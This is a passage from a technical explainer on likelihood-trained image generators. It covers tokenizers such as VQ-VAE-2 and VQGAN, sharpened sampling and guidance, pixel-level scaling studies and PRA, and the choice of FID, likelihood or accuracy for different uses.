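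Qin and colleagues tested their method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model. The original model scored 0.63 on the same test of generating requested objects. Ordinary further training on 286,000 captioned images raised the score to 0.70, while training with their method on the same images raised it to 0.78.

Diffusion models also suffer from exposure bias, yet they produce realistic images. One-pass flows trained by maximum likelihood have no pixel-by-pixel prefix, yet they produce poor ones. Exposure bias is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for unrealistic samples. It is probably worse for a PixelCNN because each colour value is final once drawn, whereas a diffusion model updates the whole image at every step and can repair earlier mistakes. The denoising stage of Li and Kluger's sampler, which starts from an image with a typical error of about 10 grey levels,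 let their PixelCNN repair mistakes too.

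## How were likelihood-trained models brought to produce realistic images?

Two changes closed most of the gap in realism with GANs. Researchers trained autoregressive models to predict the codes of a tokenizer, a network that compresses an image into a short sequence of codes and decodes them back to pixels. They also sampled from a sharpened version of the distribution the model had learned.

### Codes instead of pixels

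The hierarchical models of De Fauw and colleagues represented an image's global structure with codes but still generated the pixels with a PixelCNN. Razavi, van den Oord and Vinyals (2019), in *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2*, used an autoregressive model only for the codes. They argued that a generative model need not learn the information that lossy compression discards, since JPEG can often remove more than 80% of an image's data without a noticeable change.

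Training has two stages. In stage one, an encoder turns a 256 by 256 image into two grids of vectors, a 32 by 32 grid for overall shape and a 64 by 64 grid for local detail. The tokenizer replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 learned vectors, called the codebook, so the image becomes 5,120 whole numbers. A decoder turns these back into an image in one pass. The loss is

$$\|\mathbf{x} - D(\mathbf{e})\|^2 + \|\mathrm{sg}[E(\mathbf{x})] - \mathbf{e}\|^2 + \beta\,\|\mathrm{sg}[\mathbf{e}] - E(\mathbf{x})\|^2$$

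where $E$ is the encoder, $D$ the decoder, $\mathbf{e}$ the chosen codebook vectors, and sg an instruction to treat the bracketed quantity as a constant. The squared error at the front makes the reconstruction match the original. The other terms pull the codebook vectors and the encoder's outputs towards each other. Picking the nearest vector has no useful gradient, so the algorithm copies the decoder's gradient straight to the encoder.

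In stage two, the tokenizer stays fixed. One PixelCNN with attention layers learns to generate the small grid from the class label, and another learns to generate the large grid from the label and the small grid. Both use ordinary teacher forcing. Generating an image then takes 5,120 draws, whereas a pixel-by-pixel model would need 196,608.

Razavi and colleagues report a negative log-likelihood of 3.41 per code for the small grid and 3.45 for the large one. If these are in nats, they total only about 0.13 bits per colour value of the image. This is not a record likelihood, because it leaves out the bits needed to specify the pixels once the codes are known. A tokenizer with a single codebook entry would give every image the same codes, and a model of those codes would score a perfect zero. As Razavi and colleagues point out, likelihoods over codes can therefore be compared only between models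 that share a tokenizer. The decoder also outputs just one image per code sequence, so the whole system assigns no usable probability to a real photograph.

VQ-VAE-2's samples were varied but slightly blurry, with an FID of about 30. Much of the blur came from the tokenizer, since compressing and decoding real images was enough to raise their FID from about 2 to about 10. In another test, which relied less on fine detail, the researchers trained an ImageNet classifier only on generated images and tested it on real ones. Its accuracy was 55% after training on samples from the likelihood-trained VQ-VAE-2, 43% with samples from the GAN BigGAN-deep, and 73% with real photographs. A classifier that has never seen an ostrich in close-up will tend to miss real close-ups, so a model whose samples lack variety scores lower on this test.

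### A tokenizer trained as a GAN

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, kept the two stages and changed the tokenizer's loss. Their tokenizer, VQGAN, replaces the squared error on pixels with a perceptual loss, which like LPIPS compares image features. It also adds a discriminator that judges small patches of the reconstruction:

$$\min_{E,G,\mathcal{Z}}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VQ}} + \lambda\big(\log D(\mathbf{x}) + \log(1 - D(\hat{\mathbf{x}}))\big)\Big]$$

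Here $G$ is the decoder, $D$ the discriminator, $\mathcal{Z}$ the codebook, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ the reconstruction, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VQ}}$ the stage-one loss, which includes the perceptual term. The weight $\lambda$ changes during training to balance the gradients of the perceptual and adversarial losses.

If the codes record that a region is grass but not where each blade lies, the decoder minimizes squared error by outputting the average of all the possible arrangements, which is a green smear. A discriminator can easily distinguish this smear from real grass, so training against one teaches the decoder to generate plausible blades. The decoder is then a GAN generator that takes codes as input instead of random noise.

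Esser and colleagues measured how much the new losses helped by compressing real validation images, decoding them, and computing the FID of the results against the training images.

| Tokenizer | Code grid | Codebook size | Adversarial and perceptual losses | FID of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE-2 | 64 × 64 and 32 × 32 | 512 | No | about 10 |
| VQGAN | 64 × 64 and 32 × 32 | 512 | Yes | 2.78 |
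| DALL-E | 32 × 32 | 8,192 | No | 33.88 |
| VQGAN | 32 × 32 | 8,192 | Yes | 3.24 |
| VQGAN | 16 × 16 | 16,384 | Yes | 7.41 |

On the grids VQ-VAE-2 uses, the new losses cut reconstruction FID by almost three quarters. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the adversarial loss from that of the perceptual loss. The last tokenizer in the table encodes a whole image as 256 codes of 14 bits each, or 448 bytes.

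In stage two, a Transformer learns to predict the 256 codes in raster order by ordinary maximum likelihood. The short sequence limits exposure bias because the model has fewer chances to make a mistake. If each draw had a 0.1% chance of a mistake, 77% of 256-code sequences would contain none, but almost no sequence of 196,608 colour values would be free of them.

On CIFAR-10, with the same Transformer and computing budget, switching from pixels to codes improved FID by 19% and made sampling 14 times faster. The gain in quality was modest on these 32-by-32-pixel images but much clearer on larger images of faces. Esser and colleagues held the Transformer's window at 16 by 16 codes and varied how many pixels each code covered. With one pixel per code, the faces had no coherent structure. Codes covering 8 by 8 pixels gave faces with errors such as half a beard, and codes covering 16 by 16 pixels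 gave convincing faces.

Likelihood also seems to be a better guide to realism once a tokenizer has removed most of the detail that viewers can't see. When trained on VQGAN codes, the Transformer had a better likelihood than PixelSNAIL, a PixelCNN with attention, on all five datasets tested. It also had a better FID, 9.6 against 21.9, on a separate set of face photographs. This evidence is only suggestive because the likelihoods and FIDs come from different datasets.

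A tokenizer that reconstructs images well can still be a poor basis for generation, because its codes must also be easy to predict. Yu and colleagues found that features from the pretrained vision network DINOv2 gave a reconstruction FID of 0.62, close to the 0.53 of a standard autoencoder. Before any correction for exposure bias, the autoregressive model trained on DINOv2 features had a sample FID of 15.1, compared with 3.2 for the one trained on the autoencoder's representation.

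### Sharpening the distribution

Dividing the logits, the scores that go into the softmax, by a temperature below 1 makes likely codes even more likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable codes, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

Classifier-free guidance, the commonest kind of guidance, applies the same rule as Visual Prefix Guidance to the class label instead of the prefix. It trains one network both with class labels and without them, and at each step of sampling it computes

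$$\ell = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{class}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{none}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{class}}$ are the logits given the label, $\ell_{\text{none}}$ the logits without it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Suppose a model is drawing a tiger and the next code can be stripes, grass or sky. With the label, the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Without it, they are 0, 1 and 0, because grass is common in all kinds of photographs. At $\alpha = 1$, the guided logits are 4, 1 and 0.

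| Sampling rule | Stripes | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Guidance with α = 1 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |

Guidance favours codes that the label makes more likely, whereas lowering the temperature favours codes that were already likely, so grass loses more probability under guidance. By Bayes' rule, the guided probability of a code is proportional to its ordinary probability times $p(\text{label} \mid \text{code})^\alpha$. Classifier guidance, an older method, gets the same effect in diffusion models from a separate classifier trained on noisy images. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes that stronger guidance reduces variety.

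GANs can also restrict sampling to improve image quality. BigGAN's truncation redraws any noise value beyond a threshold, which keeps the noise near the centre of its distribution, where the generator's images are more typical and usually better. Razavi and colleagues instead generated many images and kept those that an ImageNet classifier assigned most confidently to the intended class, a method that works for any model with class labels. This cut VQ-VAE-2's FID from about 30 to about 10, and it worked better than truncation even on BigGAN-deep.

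Esser and colleagues put these rules side by side on 256 by 256 ImageNet. ADM is a diffusion model.

| Model | Sampling rule | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE-2 | None | about 31 | about 45 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | Classifier filter | about 10 | about 330 |
| VQGAN | Top 973 of 16,384 codes | 29.20 | 47 |
| VQGAN | Top 250 codes | 15.98 | 79 |
| VQGAN | Top 600 codes, best 5% by classifier | 5.20 | 280 |
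| VQGAN | Mixed top-k, best 0.5% by classifier | 6.59 | 403 |
| BigGAN-deep | Truncation at 1.0, its most varied setting | 6.84 | 204 |
| ADM | No guidance | 10.94 | 101 |
| ADM | Guidance of strength 1 | 4.59 | 187 |
| ADM | Guidance of strength 10 | 9.11 | 284 |
| Real validation images | – | 1.62 | 234 |

With the mildest filter, VQGAN has almost the same FID as VQ-VAE-2 with none. VQGAN had about a tenth of the parameters and a twentieth of the codes, so the comparison is uneven, but the adversarial tokenizer clearly did not lower the FID on its own. Sampling from only the 250 most likely codes nearly halved VQGAN's FID, and the classifier filter took it below BigGAN-deep's. Filtering too strictly, by keeping only the best 0.5% of images, worsens the FID and raises the Inception Score far above that of real photographs, because the images become more typical of their classes than photographs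 are.

Sharpening changes the model that maximum likelihood chose. Top-k sampling gives zero probability to any image that contains a discarded code. Even if the top 250 codes included the real one at 99% of positions, 92% of real images would contain at least one code outside the top 250, and the model's negative log-likelihood would be infinite. The improvement in FID supports the view that maximum likelihood leaves too much probability on images that never occur, but it fits exposure bias equally well, because a sampler that avoids improbable codes also makes fewer errors.

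Likelihood-trained models gain so much from filtering because it removes bad samples but can't add kinds of image that a GAN never produces. A review of VQ-VAE-2 published by NeurIPS (2019) argued that filtering favours models that over-generalise over models that drop modes.

### Training against a discriminator

Filtering discards most of the generated images, and a sharper sampler leaves the model's errors in place. Ak, Xu and colleagues (2020) tried to correct the model itself in *Incorporating Reinforced Adversarial Learning in Autoregressive Image Generation*. They began with a VQ-VAE tokenizer and a PixelCNN trained by maximum likelihood. The PixelCNN then generated codes, the VQ-VAE's frozen decoder turned them into an image, and a discriminator scored the image's patches.

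A GAN generator learns by passing the discriminator's gradient back through the image, but a discrete code blocks that gradient. Ak and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead:

$$\nabla_\theta J \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t})\; R_t\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is the code at step $t$ and $R_t$ is the reward that follows it, computed from the discriminator's scores. The update raises the probability of codes that led to convincing images. Besides changing the training objective, the method addresses exposure bias, because the network learns from its own samples.

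On 64 by 64 photographs of celebrities, FID fell from 5.35 to 3.24, better than the 4.00 of a GAN called COCO-GAN. At 128 by 128 it fell only from 58.07 to 49.24, while COCO-GAN scored 5.74. The high FIDs at this size were largely due to the tokenizer. When Ak and colleagues compared the samples with the tokenizer's reconstructions of the photographs instead of the originals, FID fell from 21.28 to 16.49.

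They also report a better negative log-likelihood, 7.05 to 7.07 against 7.55. This score measures how probable the new model's samples are under a known PixelCNN, which they had used to generate an artificial dataset, so it differs from the usual test score. It is the viewer's surprise in Huszár's argument, and a model can also lower it by repeating a few probable images. FID against the artificial data also improved, from 7.49 to 5.17, which makes such repetition less likely. Direct Discriminative Optimization later achieved a similar aim without a separate discriminator.

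### Predicting the next scale

In raster order a model must commit to the top of an image before it has settled anything below. VAR, introduced in 2024, avoids this by working through its grids of codes from the smallest, $g_1$, to the largest, $g_S$:

$$Q(\text{codes}) = Q(g_1)\; Q(g_2 \mid g_1)\; Q(g_3 \mid g_1, g_2) \cdots Q(g_S \mid g_1, \dots, g_{S-1})$$

Each factor of the likelihood covers a complete grid of codes. *Autoregressive Models in Vision* (Xiong, Liu et al., 2024) traces the tokenizer to residual quantization. The tokenizer encodes a coarse version of the image's features, subtracts what those codes capture, and encodes the remainder at the next larger size. The model draws all the codes of one grid in parallel, so a 256 by 256 image takes about 10 steps instead of 256. It generates layout before detail, as do diffusion models and the multi-scale PixelRNN of 2016.

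Xiong and colleagues estimate the computation needed to generate an $N$ by $N$ image with a plain Transformer that stores nothing between steps. It grows as $N^6$ when the model generates pixels, as $(N/k)^6$ when it generates codes that each cover $k$ by $k$ pixels, and as $(N/k)^4$ when it generates the image scale by scale. At $N = 256$ and $k = 16$, generating codes takes about 17 million times less computation than generating pixels, and generating scale by scale reduces it by another factor of 256. Real systems store intermediate results, which shrinks these ratios.

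*Learning to Expand Images for Efficient Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compiles results for several autoregressive image models. LlamaGen-XL, which generates codes in raster order with 775 million parameters, has an FID of 3.39 and takes 8.1 seconds per batch. A VAR with 600 million parameters, which generates images from coarse to fine, has an FID of 2.57 and takes 0.5 seconds. The largest VAR, with 2 billion parameters, reaches 1.92 with guidance, but Zheng and colleagues measured 4.74 without it. Yang and colleagues' own model instead starts at the centre of the image and spirals outwards in 31 steps. With 754 million parameters, it has an FID of 2.75.

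### The best scores at the end of 2026

Autoregressive models have caught up with diffusion on this benchmark. In *Autoregressive Image Generation with Masked Bit Modeling*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier lag mainly to tokenizers that kept too few bits. With 256 codes per image, they raised the codebook from $2^{10}$ entries to as many as $2^{256}$. With the largest codebook, reconstructions had an FID of 0.33, better than the 0.62 of the autoencoder used in many diffusion models. Training an ordinary softmax output layer became impractical beyond $2^{18}$ entries, so their model, BAR, uses a small extra network that fills in the bits of each code over a few passes.

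Among diffusion models, *GenFirst* (2026) reports an FID of 0.988 for EiT, whose autoencoder learns together with the generator. *SWIFT* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reaches 0.99 with a training method based on guidance. Some recent models work without a separately trained tokenizer. *Semantic Detour Flow* (2026) applies diffusion directly to pixels, and *Parallel Rollout Approximation for Pixel-Space Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) lowered the best pixel-space autoregressive FID from 3.60 to 1.94 with PRA-L. GANs trail, although *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) lowered the best one-step FID from 3.43 to 2.18 with GAT-XL/2, which generates in the compressed space of a pretrained autoencoder. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) has since reached 1.29 with W-Flow, another one-step generator.

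| Model | Type | FID with guidance | FID without guidance | FID reported without a guidance setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | Autoregressive, codes | – | – | 0.99 |
| VAR, 2 billion parameters | Autoregressive, scales | 1.92 | 4.74 | – |
| PRA-L | Autoregressive, pixels | – | – | 1.94 |
| EiT | Diffusion, compressed space | 0.988 | – | – |
| SWIFT | Diffusion, compressed space | 0.99 | 1.15 | – |
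| Semantic Detour Flow | Diffusion, pixels | 1.43 | 3.69 | – |
| W-Flow | One-step, compressed space | – | – | 1.29 |
| GAT-XL/2 | GAN, compressed space | – | – | 2.18 |

Research groups use different evaluation code, so the ranking of the models near 0.99 is not meaningful. Several of these scores are better than the 1.62 that Esser and colleagues measured for real validation photographs. FID measures closeness to the training images, and at this level a lower FID no longer shows that the pictures look more real. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a one-step generator on the Fréchet distance and got an FID of 0.72. They also found that training on features from other networks could give better-looking samples with a worse FID.

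### How much is due to likelihood?

VQGAN's results give a rough estimate of how much each method contributed. On the same code grids, the adversarial and perceptual losses lowered reconstruction FID by about 7 points. The sampling rules lowered sample FID by 24 points, from 29.20 to 5.20. Some of that 24-point drop overstates the gain in realism, because the filter is an ImageNet classifier and FID compares features from another ImageNet classifier. Even so, the sampling rules were the largest single factor in 2020. Maximum likelihood training determined which codes were chosen and how they were arranged, and so the objects, layout and variety in the images. Filtering then reduced that variety to make the samples more realistic. Training against the discriminator produced much of the fine texture.

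Guidance has mattered less as models have improved. The SWIFT paper gives the scores of several diffusion models before its own method changes them.

| What the diffusion model generates | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels (PixNerd) | 20.37 | 4.17 |
| Codes of a standard autoencoder (SD-VAE) | 5.49 | 2.32 |
| Features from the vision network DINOv2 | 2.09 | 1.98 |
| Features from the newer DINOv3 | 1.56 | 1.04 |

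The last model is larger and was trained for longer than the others. Still, a model with a good enough representation depends little on the sampler to produce realistic images.

Guidance may also do more than trade variety for quality. In a variant called autoguidance, the weaker prediction comes from a smaller or less-trained copy of the same model, so the difference between the two predictions points towards what the stronger model has yet to learn. He et al. moved this correction into training. Their model learns to predict $\mathbf{x}_0 + \alpha(\mathbf{x}_0 - D_{\text{weak}})$, a point slightly beyond the clean image $\mathbf{x}_0$, where $D_{\text{weak}}$ is the weaker model's prediction. They proved that, for an idealised learner stopped after a finite time, some positive $\alpha$ always brings the learner closer to the correct prediction. On DINOv3 features, the method cut the unguided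 FID from 1.56 to 1.15 and raised recall from 0.65 to 0.67. Guidance therefore partly corrects incomplete learning, which a larger or longer-trained model would also reduce.

The adversarial decoder looks less essential for diffusion than for autoregressive models over codes. Semantic Detour Flow has no separate decoder to supply texture, yet it reaches an FID of 1.43 with classifier-free guidance and 3.69 without it. Autoregressive models still use VQGAN-style tokenizers. For example, *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) trains its Transformers on 256 codes from a frozen VQGAN-style tokenizer with 1,024 codebook entries.

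## Can pixel-by-pixel models catch up through scale alone?

With a tokenizer, an autoregressive model doesn't have to predict most of the fine detail in an image. A large enough model might instead learn both the detail and the shapes directly from pixels. OpenAI in 2020, and later Google DeepMind, tested how much a model that predicts one pixel at a time improves through size alone.

### iGPT

In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), Chen, Radford and colleagues trained iGPT, a model with the same architecture as the language model GPT-2, on images written out as sequences of pixels in raster order. They first reduced all possible colours to a palette of 512, so each pixel became one 9-bit symbol instead of three 8-bit values, and a 32 by 32 image took 1,024 predictions instead of 3,072. The network received no information about the two-dimensional layout, so it had to learn that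 in a 32 by 32 image, the pixel 32 places back lies directly above the current one.

OpenAI described iGPT's samples and completions as coherent and diverse, but it mainly measured classification. Chen and colleagues froze the trained network, fed its internal activations to a linear classifier, and measured how often the classifier predicted the correct ImageNet class. The table shows these accuracies alongside the losses on unseen images from OpenAI's *image-gpt* code release. All figures are for 32 by 32 images.

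| Model | Parameters | Next-pixel loss (lower is better) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT-S | 76 million | 2.0895 | 41.9% |
| iGPT-M | 455 million | 2.0614 | 54.5% |
| iGPT-L | 1.4 billion | 2.0466 | 60.3% |

An 18-fold increase in size lowered the loss by only 2% but raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. Similarly, when Henighan and colleagues retrained their pixel models as classifiers, the classification error kept falling steadily with model size, even where the pixel loss had almost levelled off. They concluded that the last few bits of improvement may contain much of the information about what an image shows. Fine detail takes up most of the bits, so a large improvement in predicting shapes can reduce the total only slightly.

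iGPT therefore learned more about objects as it grew, which is an indirect sign that its samples should improve. OpenAI's announcement spoke of a correlation between sample quality and classification accuracy, but the paper measured generative performance by the loss on unseen images, which is a likelihood score. The cost was also high. iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of computing on one V100, an Nvidia chip, against about 70 for MoCo, a network with similar accuracy that learns features without generating images.

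### Equal-compute comparisons

Yan, Liang and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured samples as well as loss in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*. They trained Transformers to predict the next pixel on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, shrunk to 16 by 16, 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. They asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training images. By the rule that Henighan and colleagues use, the number of operations needed for training is roughly

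$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of pixels processed in training. For a fixed $C$, doubling the size of the model halves the number of pixels it can train on.

The study started from five base networks of 10 to 449 million parameters, each with its own compute budget. For each budget, the researchers also trained six variants with half or double the depth, the width, or both. This made 35 training runs per image size and 105 in all. They fitted a parabola to the results at each budget to find the best model size, then fitted power laws to show how the best size and the best amount of data grow with compute:

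$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{a}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{b}$$

They did this separately for three measures: next-pixel loss, classification accuracy, and the quality of completed images. For the third, a network filled in the bottom half of ImageNet photographs, and they computed the Fréchet distance using DINOv2 features instead of Inception features, because DINOv2 features reportedly agree better with human preferences. These distances are on a different scale from ordinary FIDs.

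The table gives the fitted exponents for 32 by 32 images. The last two columns show what they imply if compute increases a hundredfold.

| Measure | Exponent $a$ (model size) | Exponent $b$ (data) | Growth in model size | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-pixel loss | 0.55 | 0.45 | 12.6 times | 7.9 times |
| Classification accuracy | 0.56 | 0.44 | 13.2 times | 7.6 times |
| Completion quality | 0.49 | 0.51 | 9.5 times | 10.5 times |

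The best network for completions was already smaller than the best one for likelihood, and with these exponents the difference grows with compute. Yan and colleagues suggest that generation needs more varied examples because the network has to learn everything from the kind of object to its texture, including rare cases, but they did not test this explanation.

The exponents differ only slightly, and the fits are too imprecise to support strong conclusions from the difference. Repeating the 32 by 32 analysis with all five base networks and a larger set of reference images gave a model exponent of 0.53 instead of 0.56 for classification, and 0.48 instead of 0.49 for completions. The gap between loss and completions is 0.06. In both analyses, though, the best completions required more data than the best classification did. At 32 by 32 and $10^{24}$ operations, the projected best network for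 classification has 39.6 billion parameters and trains on 4.1 billion images, while the best for completions has 9.9 billion parameters and trains on 16.4 billion images.

Image size matters at least as much as the choice of measure. For completions, the model exponent rose from 0.45 at 16 by 16 pixels to 0.57 at 64 by 64, so at higher resolutions a larger share of any extra compute should go into model size. Completions also kept improving between 32 by 32 and 64 by 64, whereas classification improved only slightly.

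Henighan and colleagues had found a steeper exponent for model size, 0.65, at 32 by 32 resolution. Yan and colleagues attributed the difference to the earlier study's method, which estimated the loss of short training runs from intermediate points in longer ones.

### How far does the trend go?

At 32 by 32 resolution, scaling remained predictable up to five times the largest budget used for the fits. Yan and colleagues checked this by training two more models with $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations each. The model built for completions reached a Fréchet distance of 240, compared with a predicted 244, and the model built for classification reached an accuracy of 46.41%, compared with a predicted 46.39%.

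They then extended the trends to much larger budgets. This table gives the predicted Fréchet distances of completed images, and the model and data that would be needed to reach the best distance at $10^{24}$ operations.

| Image size | $10^{22}$ operations | $10^{23}$ | $10^{24}$ | Parameters at $10^{24}$ | Training images at $10^{24}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 921.7 | 867.1 | 812.6 | 9.9 billion | 66 billion |
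| 32 × 32 | 461.3 | 394.0 | 326.7 | 9.9 billion | 16.4 billion |
| 64 × 64 | 237.4 | 165.2 | 92.9 | 19.7 billion | 2.1 billion |

These distances are not comparable with the 240 from the check, because here the reference photographs keep their original resolution. Small images therefore score badly however realistic they are. Real photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 score 49.6, so a perfect model of 64 by 64 images should score about the same. The predicted 92.9 is 43 points worse than that, compared with 188 points worse at $10^{22}$ operations.

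The 64 by 64 predictions fall by about 72 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If that continued, the distance would reach 49.6 at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations and drop below zero, which is impossible, before $10^{26}$. The improvement must therefore slow at some point, and the measurements give no evidence that this would happen only after $10^{24}$. The classification predictions have the same problem, rising by 11 percentage points per tenfold increase, from 84.9% at $10^{24}$ to more than 100% at $10^{26}$.

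Yan and colleagues call the projection a theoretical estimate and acknowledge that it extends to about ten thousand times the compute they studied. It is still about 2,900 times the compute of their largest check. They also warn that models with billions of parameters may scale differently. The 92.9 is also hard to translate into realism for two reasons. The top half of every scored image is a real photograph, which gives the model a correct start and lowers the distance compared with images generated from scratch. The experiments also stop at 64 by 64 pixels, while the usual benchmark for image generators is 256 by 256, which has 16 times as many pixels.

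### Is compute the obstacle?

Yan and colleagues conclude that compute limits pixel-by-pixel models more than data does. At 64 by 64 pixels, the projected model needs about seven times as many images as JFT-300M contains, far fewer than the internet has. They expect pixel-by-pixel modelling to become feasible within five years, assuming the compute used for leading AI models grows four- to fivefold each year.

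By that standard it is already feasible. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, lists the training run of the language model Grok 4 as the largest known, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The projected image model would take about a five-hundredth of that. But there is no reason to use so much computation on images of 64 by 64 pixels when other methods need less. The paper notes that MAE and DINO, which learn features without generating images one pixel at a time, get comparable classification results with $4.6 \times 10^{20}$ and $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations.

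Generating the images would also take a lot of computation. Producing one pixel takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 64 by 64 image from the 19.7-billion-parameter model would take about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations, in 4,096 consecutive steps. PRA-L, the autoregressive model from *Parallel Rollout Approximation for Pixel-Space Autoregressive Image Generation*, needs about $5.5 \times 10^{12}$ operations for a 256 by 256 image, which is about a thirtieth of the computation for 16 times the pixels.

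### Patches instead of single pixels

PRA-L needs less computation because it predicts a patch of 16 by 16 pixels at a time, so a 256 by 256 image takes only 256 steps. The drawback is that the model has to generate all 768 colour values in a patch together. To measure the effect, the researchers compared an autoregressive model with JiT, a diffusion model that also works directly on pixels, with about 130 million parameters each. An image consisted of 256 patches in both settings, so the autoregressive model had the same number of steps in which errors could build up.

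| Setting | Colour values per patch | Diffusion, FID | Autoregressive, FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 images, 4 × 4 patches | 48 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 256 × 256 images, 16 × 16 patches | 768 | 4.56 | 7.68 |

The autoregressive model nearly matched diffusion with small patches but fell far behind with large ones. Exposure bias also contributed to this gap. Without noise in the training prefixes, the autoregressive model's FID on large patches worsened from 7.68 to 9.94.

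The PRA method addresses both problems. Its Transformer generates 16 numbers for each patch, and a small decoder turns them into 768 colour values, which join the prefix for the next step. In training, the method computes the correct 16 numbers for every patch of a real image, adds noise to them, and decodes them. The Transformer then learns to continue from these slightly wrong patches, which resemble its own output. Creating these patches in parallel avoids the slow patch-by-patch sampling that made earlier remedies for exposure bias impractical.

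The choice of prefix strongly affected FID. In a test with a medium-sized model that always predicted the 16 numbers, training on real patches gave an FID of 42.36, adding ordinary noise to them gave 32.60, and training on the decoded patches gave 2.88. Much of the high FID in the first two cases came from the decoder, whose output differs from real pixels in ways that were absent from the Transformer's training data.

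With the full method, increasing the model's size helped much less than the change of method had. The previous pixel-space autoregressive record, an FID of 3.60, belonged to FARMER, which has 1.9 billion parameters. PRA-S beat it with an FID of 2.58 and 135 million parameters. Nearly quadrupling the parameters, to 511 million in PRA-L, brought the rest of the gain. By the six-operations rule, training PRA-L took roughly $10^{21}$ operations, about a thousandth of the budget in the next-pixel projection.

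This success doesn't show that likelihood training on pixels was enough. PRA's Transformer minimises a squared error on the 16 numbers, and its decoder learns partly from LPIPS. The reported scores also depend on guidance, with its strength tuned for each model. PRA doesn't use a separately trained tokenizer, but it keeps the compressed representation and the perceptual loss that made tokenizers useful.

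## Which score should be used for which purpose?

Researchers compare PRA-L and most other recent image generators by FID, but generating images is only one use of a generative model. Theis and colleagues concluded in 2015 that researchers should evaluate a model on its intended application, because a good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another.

### Lossless compression

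Likelihood is the right score for lossless compression because it gives the size of the compressed file. How realistic the samples look doesn't matter. Even using the mixture that outputs static 99% of the time would add less than a byte to each compressed image.

Missing some kinds of image is a much worse fault in a compressor than in a generator. Suppose a model matches 99% of photographs perfectly and gives the rest zero probability. Its samples would look real, but it could not encode the other 1% of photographs, and its average negative log-likelihood would be infinite.

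Likelihood does not measure decompression speed. A PixelCNN has to recover each colour value before it can predict the next one, so decompressing an image takes as many consecutive steps as sampling one.

### Inpainting and classification

A model with bad samples can still be good at filling in missing pixels or naming what a picture shows. To prove this, Theis and colleagues extended the static mixture to an unknown quantity $y$, which can be the missing pixels or a class label:

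$$0.01\,p(\mathbf{x})\,p(y \mid \mathbf{x}) + 0.99\,q(\mathbf{x})\,q(y \mid \mathbf{x})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the part of the image that the user supplies, $p$ is the good model and $q$ is the source of static. Bayes' rule turns the mixture into a prediction of $y$:

$$\alpha\,p(y \mid \mathbf{x}) + (1-\alpha)\,q(y \mid \mathbf{x})$$

The weight $\alpha$ follows the same formula as for a prefix, with $\mathbf{x}$ in the prefix's place.

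Suppose $\mathbf{x}$ is the top half of a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 1,536 colour values, and $p$ needs 3 bits per value while static needs 8. Then $p(\mathbf{x})$ is $2^{7680}$ times as large as $q(\mathbf{x})$. The 99-to-1 prior odds in favour of static are a factor of only $2^{6.6}$, so $1-\alpha$ is about $10^{-2310}$ and the prediction is practically identical to that of $p$.

A model that produces bad samples can still make good predictions, but a good likelihood does not guarantee that it will. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) classified CIFAR-10 images with a PixelCNN that takes the class label as input, using Bayes' rule to pick the class under which each image is most probable. The PixelCNN was right 60% of the time, compared with 93% for an ordinary classifier trained on real images.

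Likelihood barely reflects how well a model classifies images, because a class label carries only a few bits of information per image. Anyone who wants a classifier should therefore measure classification accuracy.

### Outlier detection

Likelihood can be a poor score for detecting outliers, meaning images unlike those in the training data. A good model ought to give such images low probability, but Dalal and colleagues found that a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 gave some of them higher probability than CIFAR-10 test images. The test images took 2.92 bits per dimension, while images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, took only 2.1. An entirely white image took 0.16 bits per dimension and an entirely black one 0.008, or about 25 bits for the whole picture. Plain images score well because their pixels are easy to predict, whatever they show.

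They turned the scores into detectors with two rules. One accepts an image if its score is no more than two standard deviations worse than the training average, and the other also rejects images that score more than two standard deviations better. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian to each class's features from an image classifier. The table gives the share of images that each method accepted as CIFAR-10.

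| Images | Likelihood, one-sided rule | Likelihood, two-sided rule | Classifier features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.7% | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| SVHN house numbers | 100% | 90.9% | 37.3% |
| WGAN-GP samples | 0% | 0% | 69.7% |
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| All black or all white | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Both likelihood rules accepted nearly all the house numbers and rejected every GAN sample, although the researchers could not tell those samples from real photographs by eye. Rejecting them would be useful for catching generated images, but not for recognising unfamiliar subjects.

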